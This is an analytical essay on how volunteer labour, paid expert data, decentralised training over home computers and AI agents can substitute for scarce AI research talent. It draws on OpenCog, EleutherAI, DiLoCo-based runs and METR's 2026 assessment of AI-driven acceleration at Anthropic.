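Mahoney explained on a mailing list in 2011 that people would join out of self-interest, because a program that gave useful answers would gain a reputation, and its owner could then charge others for a higher place in its rankings. Another member objected that this still seemed to favour big companies. Mahoney replied that they would keep their better reputations but lose the advantage of having more content. He expected the software to be a tiny part of the effort, and noted that one person had written the first versions of the Web's basic standards in six weeks. He expected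 nearly all the cost to come from computers and human knowledge.

Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, recalls his estimate from 2013 that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, or a thousand trillion. Most of this was for collecting a billion bits of knowledge from each person as fast as people can speak or type. Clark (2017), in *Import AI*, a newsletter, gives the assumed speed as 7 bits per second. This is about what someone produces by typing 70 words a minute, if each character carries one bit of information that the reader could not have guessed. For seven billion people, the figures imply:

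10^9 bits / 7 bits per second = 143 million seconds, or about 40,000 hours per person

40,000 hours × 7 billion people = 2.8 × 10^14 hours

$10^15 / 2.8 × 10^14 hours = about $3.60 an hour

Forty thousand hours per person is 20 years of full-time work for everyone on Earth, although in Mahoney's design people would supply much of the knowledge through their ordinary messages. The price of a quadrillion dollars is less absurd when compared with the cost of the work the system would replace. In *The future of AGI* (2019), an exchange with Goertzel, Mahoney put the world's spending on human work at $87 trillion a year. The system would cost 11 to 12 years of that spending.

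Goertzel replied that the speed of speech was not a limit. Face-recognition programs already learned from huge numbers of photographs at once, and he expected AI to learn from the Web the same way once it could understand language. He has been right. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, fragments of words averaging about four characters. By the same reckoning, that is about 6 × 10^13 bits, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Mahoney wanted to collect. Paying people $3.60 an hour to type it all would have cost about $9 billion, but most of the text was already on the internet. Such text is not always free. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

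The estimate also falls sharply if people mostly know the same things. If 99% of a person's knowledge is also available from someone else or from a book, the system needs only 400 hours from each person, and the cost drops to $10 trillion. That is still more than twelve times what the largest cloud companies are investing in AI infrastructure in 2026.

Some of Mahoney's argument still holds. His estimate was for replacing everybody's work, which takmore than a single AGI. A system that took over people's jobs would have to learn things nobody has published, such as how a particular hospital arranges its operations or what a particular customer tends to complain about. It could learn much of this from emails and company records, or by watching people work, without anyone having to dictate it. His estimate also called for 10^26 operations per second, about 6,000 times what the roughly 16 million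 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 provided.

Nobody has built the network on a large scale. Mahoney himself chose to work on text compression instead of writing the network's first program. The software may have cost less than the rest of the project, but somebody still had to want to write it without pay. A message network is also of little use to its first members until many others join.

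### OpenCog and the missing money

Goertzel spent much longer trying to build AGI with a mixture of paid staff and volunteers. His company Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. When the company failed, he and some colleagues carried on at the consulting business Novamente, and in 2008 they released part of their software as the open-source project OpenCog. Novamente and a charity, the Singularity Institute, paid some of the people who worked on OpenCog, and others volunteered. Goertzel thought volunteers might reach AGI with no funding, but that it would be particularly difficult.

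By 2010 the team had built perhaps 40% of the design, according to *What would it take to move rapidly*. Goertzel compared the design to a brain and warned that building 40% of it would not produce 40% of its abilities. The team had chosen most of the finished parts because Novamente's paying customers could use them, and Goertzel thought other parts would have been better for AGI.

Goertzel asked for $25 million over five years to fund a team of 33. Ten would program the AI, 15 would work on infrastructure, robots and virtual worlds, and eight would test, document and manage the work. At an average of $130,000 a year each, staff would take up most of the budget. Moving the project to Brazil or China would roughly halve the cost. The aim was an "AGI toddler", a robot or simulated character that could respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel expected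 this to take between three and eight years. He wanted about half the team to have worked on OpenCog or Novamente before, because newcomers would otherwise spend too long learning the system. Volunteers with a few hours a week would have found it even harder to learn.

In 2010 Goertzel had nearly secured enough money to employ a handful of people for two years. In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Kruel asked what he would do with $100,000 for charity, and Goertzel answered that he would give it to OpenCog, which he said could make great use of it. By his own figures, $100,000 would have paid one person for about nine months.

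Under a 2011 timetable, OpenCog was to reach full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. Mahoney reviewed the project at the start of 2019 and found that its vision and learning programs had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. The language analyser relied on hand-written rules, which were brittle and could not learn from ordinary text. The database meant to connect everything worked poorly across several computers, and the developers had never joined the parts together. Investors and developers had lost interest. Vepstas (2019), one of OpenCog's original developers, praised the review and said that he and Mahoney seemed to think alike.

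Goertzel accepted that OpenCog's funding and progress had both fallen short of his hopes, but he still believed in its design. He pointed out that neural networks had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and 1970s, then succeeded once funding and suitable hardware arrived. The comparison is only partly fair, because neural networks produced results that investors could judge. AlexNet, for example, won an important contest after a few days of training on two gaming graphics cards. OpenCog's design is meant to produce general intelligence only when all its parts work together, so a funder can't find out whether it works without spending a lot. Goertzel understood this problem and hoped for a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik did for space travel.

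Two episodes partly test Goertzel's claim that OpenCog mainly lacked money. If Webmind kept its 45 researchers for three years, they did 135 person-years of work, not much less than the 165 in the 2010 plan. Goertzel valued the lessons from that work, including what not to do, but it did not produce an AI with a toddler's abilities. In December 2017 SingularityNET, an organisation he had founded that year, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens, more than he had asked for in 2010. Much of OpenCog's development moved there, but the test is imperfect because SingularityNET also spent money on a marketplace for AI services.

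SingularityNET later combined its token with those of two other projects, Fetch and Ocean. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260*, Goertzel says that the aim was a larger and more varied network, and that more projects could join. His colleagues have rebuilt OpenCog's database as part of a new system called Hyperon and created MeTTa, a programming language for it. They also have an agent, OmegaClaw, which adds Hyperon's memory and logical reasoning to a language model. The language model now supplies much of what the agent can do, although Goertzel long said that a language model could not be the main part of an AGI.

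Goertzel, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, describes this technology in 2026 as early but able to grow, and thinks human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months, or easily 36 to 48. He is looking for researchers, managers and investors for another organisation, OpenBGI. Part of his case is that scaling now brings smaller gains than it did. He says ten times the training compute yields only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and that reasoning over long tasks is improving slowly. The second claim seems to conflict with METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. More money in 2010 would certainly have sped up OpenCog's programming, but there is little sign that it would have produced AGI, since Webmind and SingularityNET had money and did not get close.

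### Volunteers and language models

From 2020, volunteers tried to copy models that companies were already building. They had a working method, and the main difficulty was the expense.

| Project | Contributors | Main output | Who paid for compute | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, from July 2020 | An open online group, with 17 authors on the paper about its largest early model | 825 gibibytes of training text, and models with up to 20 billion parameters | Google, then the cloud company CoreWeave | A non-profit institute with paid staff since 2023 |
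| BigScience, 2021–22 | More than 1,000 researchers | BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters | French public research bodies, with a grant worth about €3 million | Ended, and some organisers moved to a project on models for code |
| OpenAssistant, 2022–23 | More than 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages and 461,292 ratings for training chatbots | Stability AI and other sponsors | Closed, with its data still free to use |

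All three projects trained their main models on chips provided by a company or a government, not on the volunteers' own computers. This dependence limited them at least as much as the lack of salaries did. EleutherAI set out to reproduce GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but had to wait while CoreWeave built a cluster during a worldwide chip shortage. Its 20-billion-parameter model used about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

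EleutherAI's volunteers did their most lasting work on tools. Many developers trained models on its text collection, the Pile, and its program for testing language models became a standard that companies also use. One or two skilled people could write a new test or prepare a new source of text, and it stayed useful after they stopped. The group never trained a model as large as GPT-3 or released a public chatbot. It also had trouble keeping its leaders. Two of the three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, started a company in 2022, and the third, Leo Gao, went to OpenAI.

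BigScience got its scale from an organised network of researchers and Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. Volunteers were especially good at finding and checking text in languages they spoke. Its language model, BLOOM, learned from 46 human languages, and no lab at the time would have had employees who could read them all. But a small group of engineers trained the model, using 384 A100 chips for nearly four months. Several worked for Hugging Face, the company that started the project, and specialists at Nvidia and Microsoft helped them. Many of the other participants had university salaries, so BigScience relied largely on labour that other organisations were paying for.

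BLOOM used slightly more training compute than GPT-3 but did worse in a 2022 Stanford University comparison of language models, which used mostly English tests. The comparison is a little unfair because BLOOM spent much of its training on other languages. BigScience later taught a version of BLOOM to follow instructions, using existing collections of tasks. The bigger problem was that BigScience did not collect large numbers of human judgements about which answers were better, which OpenAI had done for ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out four months after BLOOM and was far more useful to ordinary people.

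OpenAssistant tried to fill that gap. LAION, a German non-profit, built a website where volunteers wrote questions, played the part of the assistant and rated each other's messages. The average volunteer wrote 12 messages and gave 34 ratings, though a few did much more. If a message took five minutes and a rating took one, the volunteers did about 21,000 hours of work in total, or ten person-years. The dataset reflected who volunteered. English and Spanish accounted for 71% of the messages, and 89% of the contributors who answered a survey were men. The project could get plenty of good conversations from volunteers interested in chatbots, but it could not commission 1,000 hours of work from accountants or nurses.

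By the time OpenAssistant closed in October 2023, Meta had released Llama 2 for free. Paid annotators had made more than 1.4 million comparisons between answers for Llama 2, three times the number of ratings OpenAssistant had. Running a chatbot every day also means paying for chips and fixing faults. Volunteers can do the maintenance, but it is less attractive than starting something new.

### Paying experts to teach models

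Frontier labs now pay for the kind of work that volunteers did for OpenAssistant. In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue estimates that outside vendors sell roughly $7 billion of training data a year, not counting the labs' own work. Simple conversations make up a shrinking share of these sales. Labs increasingly want practice tasks, in which a model does a realistic piece of work and a program or a list of criteria determines whether it succeeded. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators while announcing plans to hire ten times as many specialists.

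Pay depends heavily on what people know. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI labs, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 of them over $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of more than $85 an hour. OpenAI paid former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for them. Mercor offered $16 an hour for general work in November 2025, after ending a similar project that had paid $21. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on experts and practice tasks in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, and that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments within a year.

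If vendors keep 30% of the $7 billion and pay out the rest at $85 an hour, they buy 58 million hours of work, about what 28,000 full-time workers do in a year. A volunteer project would need about 370,000 people giving three hours a week to match that. If volunteers lost as much time to messages, training and review as in the earlier example, and the paid experts lost none, the project would need nearly a million people. The real number of paid hours is probably higher, since many annotators earn far less than $85 an hour.

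A small amount of expert work can provide a lot of training. A task that takes an expert ten hours to write costs $850 at Mercor's average rate, and a model can then attempt it thousands of times, learning from each result. Mahoney assumed that all knowledge has to come from people at typing speed, so the estimate excluded this kind of training. In 58 million hours, people could type only about 2% as much text as Llama 3 learned from.

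Extra money also increases supply more easily here than in hiring researchers. A lawyer can write practice tasks for ten hours a week without leaving her job, so a lab can draw on millions of professionals who would never join it. Supply should therefore respond fairly strongly to higher pay, at least until labs need the few people with knowledge the models lack. Depue expects spending on data to grow more than tenfold by 2030 and argues that labs should invest as much in it as in compute. They are still far from that, since $7 billion is less than 1% of what the largest cloud companies are investing in AI infrastructure in 2026.

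Even the richest labs depend on volunteers, because much of the best free text comes from people who wrote it for reasons other than training AI. Editors wrote Wikipedia for its readers, and programmers answered each other's questions on Stack Overflow. That supply can shrink when people ask models for help instead of each other. Stack Overflow received more than 90% fewer new questions in December 2025 than in the month ChatGPT appeared, so labs may have to pay programmers for explanations they once wrote for free.

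## Training a model on volunteers' computers

Volunteers can also lend a project their computers, which takes almost none of their time once the software is running. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic brought it many new members. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), this was faster than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined.

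Folding@home's work suits home computers because each task can run without information from the others. The project sends each computer a protein in some starting position, and the computer simulates a tiny fraction of a second of its movement and sends back the result. If a computer drops out, the project gives its task to another.

Ordinary model training doesn't divide this way, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Many chips can share a step by working on different pieces of text, but they have to combine the changes they compute before any of them can start the next step. In a data centre they do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

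### Sending an update over a home connection

Suppose volunteers want to train a model with 10 billion parameters, and an update takes 2 bytes for each parameter. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second:

10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 GB, or 160 gigabits

160 gigabits / 100 megabits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second would carry the same update in 0.4 seconds. If a training step takes 30 seconds of calculation, a home computer that synchronises after every step spends 98% of its time waiting. If it synchronises after every 500 steps, it calculates for a little over four hours and then waits 27 minutes, which adds about 11% to the calculation time.

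Most home connections are slower at uploading. Epoch AI puts typical upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second, at which sending the update takes 44 minutes and adds 18%. It calculates that ordinary training of a model as large as DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over such a connection.

### How DiLoCo works

Decentralised training means training one model on computers in many places that communicate over ordinary internet links. Most of the large attempts build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. One round goes like this:

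1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each participant trains its copy alone for several hundred steps, called inner steps.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only the difference.
4. In the outer step, the system averages these differences and uses the average to update the shared model.
5. Every participant downloads the new shared model and begins the next round.

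In its simplest form, the outer step is:

new model = old model − α × average of (old model − participant's model)

With α = 1, the new model is the average of everyone's copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. A participant can be one computer or a building full of chips, and Douillard and colleagues mainly had the second case in mind.

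They tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight participants that synchronised every 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same compute, text and time gave 15.30. A single machine that did the same amount of calculation one step after another reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when participants synchronised every 1,000 steps than when they synchronised every 50. The experiments were small, and most started from a model that had already been through ordinary training.

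The loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Nobody has tried a run with close to 10,000 participants, but if the pattern continued, it would need about six times the compute of a data-centre run for the same result.

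### Making the updates smaller

Developers also compress what each participant sends, for example by storing each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the company Prime Intellect, used 8 bits, and *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) used 4, which would shrink the 20 GB update to 5 GB. Streaming DiLoCo also sends the model in parts while the next calculations run, so participants spend less time waiting.

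A more drastic method is to leave most of the update out. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided most of the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. A number took 2 bits and its position in the block took 12. Compared with sending every number at 32 bits, the update was smaller by a factor of:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146

Each participant recorded what it had left out of each update and added most of it to the next, so it eventually sent small but persistent changes.

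With this compression, the 10-billion-parameter update shrinks to about 270 MB and takes 22 seconds to upload. Downloading takes longer because in this system every participant collects everyone else's updates. At 100 megabits per second, the download takes about seven minutes with 20 participants and would take six hours with 1,000.

The speeds reported for Covenant-72B seem to contain an error. Lidin and colleagues report that 20 participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then synchronised in 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, so downloading the other 19 participants' updates at that speed would take ten minutes. The figures agree if the limit was 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast and a speed few homes have.

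It is hard to say how much compression reduces a model's quality at this scale. Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% to Llama's 65.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 80.6% to Llama's 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Covenant-72B was also trained on newer, better-filtered text, which could hide a loss from compression. Epoch AI thinks the losses are modest so far, though many of the methods have not been tested together.

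### When the model doesn't fit

In DiLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores other numbers alongside each parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 GB, while a good gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB, enough for 1.5 billion.

The company Pluralis Research gets around this by splitting the model across machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model divided into seven stages of four to six layers each. Each machine held only one stage, did its part of the calculation on a piece of text, and sent the result to a machine holding the next stage. Pluralis compressed these intermediate results about 100-fold. Several machines held copies of each stage, and every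 20 steps they averaged 5% of their parameters, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

This approach should work better for larger models, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the calculation it needs but only doubles the data it sends. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as much text per unit of chip speed as a cluster of H100s did with a similar model. Its error in predicting text stayed close to that of a data-centre run that used the same compression, so the comparison covers the harm done by slow and unreliable machines but not the harm done by compression.

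Running a finished model on volunteers' computers is easier than training one. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* describes a network in which each volunteer loads part of a model, and together they can run models with up to 405 billion parameters. The network generates up to six tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, which is fast enough for a conversation.

### How many home computers a large run would need

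Take a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of xAI's Grok 4, and suppose that each home graphics card sustains 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second. That is about 30% of an RTX 4090's top speed. For a run of 100 days:

10^27 / (5 × 10^13 × 8.64 million seconds) = about 2.3 million cards

The cards would have to run day and night. If their owners made them available for only eight hours a day, the project would need almost 7 million cards. The assumed speed is also optimistic, since the machines in the stages of Pluralis-8B that were open to outsiders averaged only about 20% of their top speed.

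Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards and millions of ordinary processor cores at one point in 2020. At its peak speed, it would have needed 13 years for this run. In 100 days, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of life elsewhere, attracted more than five million people over 21 years. It may therefore be possible to find millions of volunteers, but few of them would own a card worth over a thousand dollars. Salad, which pays people for the use of their graphics cards, has 60,000 active on a typical day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*.

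If the project had 2.3 million cards and 230 of them shared each copy of the model, there would be 10,000 copies. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, the finished model would then be only about as good as one trained in a data centre with a sixth of the compute.

### The largest runs so far

Two of the largest runs, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, accepted only participants whom the organisers had approved in advance. The other two, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, let anyone with suitable hardware apply. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

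| Run | Parameters | Tokens of text | Training compute | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 approved participants at a time, with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience, first run, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time, with 8 or more B200s each |
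| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time, and Pluralis's own |

0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a model with 107 billion parameters, which it trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. The number of parameters isn't enough to establish the record, because a large model trained on little text can take less compute than a smaller one trained on a lot. The company began retraining the model in public in March 2026.

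Hardly any of this was volunteering of the kind Folding@home relies on. A server with eight B200s costs several hundred thousand dollars, and Covenant-72B's participants earned tokens, a kind of digital currency, for useful updates. INTELLECT-1 also ran on data-centre chips.

Pluralis-8B comes closest to a run on home computers, since it admitted mostly consumer graphics cards. But the typical outside machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, about ten times as much as a well-equipped gaming PC, so many were probably servers. About a fifth of the outside machines had the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis also ran at least 44 machines itself. If Pluralis's machines were equally fast throughout the network, outsiders supplied a little under half of the total speed. Applications came from 612 internet addresses, and Pluralis accepted 208 of them. Pluralis wants contributors to own such models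 jointly, so some applicants may have hoped for a return.

Genuine volunteers have trained much smaller models. In 2021, Diskin and colleagues reported that 40 participants had together trained a language model for Bengali.

One part of modern training does resemble Folding@home. When a model learns to reason by trial and error, many computers can attempt problems independently while a smaller group of machines updates the model from the results. The computers attempting problems can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters and using more than 800 machines. The machines attempting problems did four times as much calculation as those updating the model. However, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

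### The gap to the frontier

Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical obstacle rules out training a model on volunteers' computers. Epoch AI mostly agrees, and expects a shortage of participants' compute to limit such training more than technical obstacles do.

The largest decentralised training runs have used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years.

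Epoch AI looked at the size of other networks to judge whether this growth can last. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak could do the 2 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out above. The machines that mine Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold, but probably won't catch up this decade.

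The first year since that analysis supports the more cautious end. If the record had grown 20-fold a year, it would have reached roughly 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, but neither of the large runs completed in 2026 came near that. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply that Covenant-72B's network averaged about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, 1/35 of the speed of Folding@home in 2020.

A lab with unlimited money has little reason to train on volunteers' computers, because it can build data centres that do the work more efficiently. The same methods may still help it spread a training run over several of its own sites when no single site has enough power.

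### Dropouts and bad updates

Outside machines joined Pluralis-8B's training run 669 times and left 607 times in about five weeks. Only about 60 could take part at once, so the average stay was around three days. Each new machine needed about seven hours to bring its copy of the model up to date before its work counted, so lending a computer for one evening would have contributed nothing. When many machines left together about two thirds of the way through, the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

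More participants would not simply have made up for the departures, because copies of a stage drift apart between rounds of averaging, and having more copies raises the risk that they drift too far. Avraham and colleagues decided against adding machines to the slowest stage for this reason, although it was slowing the whole network.

An open network also has to deal with people who send faulty updates or pretend to do the work. Covenant-72B used a program called Gauntlet, which applied a participant's update to the model and checked whether the model got better at predicting a small sample of text. If the update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, Gauntlet gave a negative score because the update might have been copied. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that no one participant could dominate. On average, about 24 participants sent updates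 in each round and the network used 17, partly because it accepted no more than 20.

Before a machine could join, Pluralis's server checked that it was running unmodified software and had at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The server also removed machines that failed two of any three consecutive rounds of averaging. These measures seem to have worked, but they exclude most home computers and leave the company in control of who takes part.

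### Electricity and tokens

Volunteers pay for the electricity their computers use in training. Tom's Hardware estimates that an RTX 4090 running around the clock uses $40 to $50 of electricity a month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 400 watts, each card in the imagined run would use about $144 of electricity over 100 days, and all 2.3 million would use about $330 million. The cards alone would draw over 900 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. An H100 that reached 40% of its top speed would do more than four times as much calculation with the same electricity, so the volunteers' compute would be expensive even if the project paid nothing for it.

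Some people will pay that for a cause they believe in, as Folding@home's members did. Others will need something in return. Salad's prices start at 2 cents an hour, or less than $15 a month, and the card's owner gets only part of that. The cheapest cards use less electricity than an RTX 4090, but their owners still make a small profit at best. Microsoft has sought a patent on a system that would reward PC owners with software, access to AI models or money, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train*. Microsoft has not announced a product.

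A project with little cash can promise a reward in tokens, because it can create them itself and their value depends on what buyers expect. Tokens can attract a lot of hardware, but that hardware may not do useful work. According to a preprint cited by Tom's Hardware, Pearl, a network that advertised its token mining as AI work, ran the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090 cards on random calculations and produced no useful AI computation. That would be more graphics cards than Folding@home had.

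Even well-designed payments did not attract enough participants to Covenant-72B, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen its training schedule. The company behind the run, Covenant AI, has since left Bittensor, the network that issued the tokens. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused a Bittensor co-founder of holding far more control than the network admitted and said that Bittensor had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported the accusations without independent confirmation. Bittensor's token lost about 18% of its value when the news came out, which reduced the value of any training pay that participants still held in tokens.

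## Buying research labour in the form of AI

A lab that cannot find enough researchers can now buy some of its research labour as compute, by running AI agents. These are models that carry out multi-step tasks, writing programs, running them and reacting to the results, without a person directing each step. Hiring an experienced researcher usually means taking her from another lab, whereas starting another copy of a model requires only available chips. Part of the talent shortage therefore becomes a shortage of inference compute.

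The same chips also supply more of this labour every year. Tadepalli estimates that the compute AI needs for a fixed piece of work falls about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. At the central rate, a lab whose chips can run 10,000 agents today could run 25,000 equally good ones in a year without buying more chips. The labs' human staff has grown almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year, but that required extensive hiring.

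How much human talent buying AI labour replaces depends on what the agents can do. Figures from a single company differ widely because they measure different things.

### From lines of code to progress

| Measure | What it counts | Value at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Code a model wrote, out of all the code merged | Over 80% (May) |
| Code per engineer | Code merged per person per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter) |
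| Self-reported speed-up | How much more productive staff think they are | About 12 times (October) |
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster the same staff would have to work to match the help from AI | About 2.5 times (estimate from second-quarter code) |
| Overall progress | How fast models improve, compared with earlier years | About 2 times (October estimate) |

The share of code written by AI is the least informative measure. If engineers had a model type exactly what they would have typed themselves, the share would reach 100% even if nobody worked faster. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, according to company figures quoted by Winsome Marketing.

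Self-reports are not much better. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

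A true 12-fold gain should also be visible in the models. By Redwood Research's formula, staff working 12 times as fast would almost triple the pace of overall progress, which is at the top of the range METR finds plausible.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead inferred serial labour acceleration from the eightfold rise in code. The calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that coding and other work combine in Cobb–Douglas form:

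serial labour acceleration = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The result hardly depends on how easily coding can substitute for other work, because researchers would have adjusted how they spend their time. If the two are complements, with σ at 0.5, researchers would spend less time coding as it got easier, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive to raise total coding output eightfold. The time saved goes into thinking and experiments, and the staff's effective speed rises 2.75 times. With σ at 3, researchers would spend 95% of their time coding, each hour would be only 4.2 times as productive, and effective speed would rise 3.07 times.

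If σ were 0, the eightfold rise would be impossible. Researchers could at most double their other work by giving it all their time, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. If the additional code is useful, research does not require coding and other work in fixed proportions.

That condition is the weak point. Kwa's estimate is 2.3 to 2.7 if AI helps less with the code that matters most. AI may also write longer programs for the same job. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83 lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Staff may also write programs they don't need because it has become easy and fun. A reader replying to Kwa objected that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa settles on about 2.5 but notes that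 others at METR disagree. By Redwood Research's formula, that would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Researchers can measure how fast the models improve instead of guessing what the code is worth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) describes an 11-week study inside the company. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined training compute, headcount, AI use and the test results of unreleased models.

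METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

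METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. At that share, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood Research's formula, staff would have to work almost four times as fast to produce that gain, which is more than Kwa's estimate for the spring but only about a third of what employees reported. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

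These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower number could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

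In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have got large-scale reasoning training to work later than OpenAI did, and that AI labour may explain little. The industry's best scores on the Epoch index also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI had just introduced models trained to reason at length, and almost all of the change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor a year later.

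This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, but it does not show what has happened since. Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new, steady rate if a new training method explains everything, whereas progress should keep accelerating with each new model if better agents explain most of it. A year of noisy data is too little to distinguish these explanations.

METR had better evidence but could not publish it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it cut most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details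 were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. If he is right, a richer rival could not get the same speed-up just by running more agents, because it would also have to learn how to use them.

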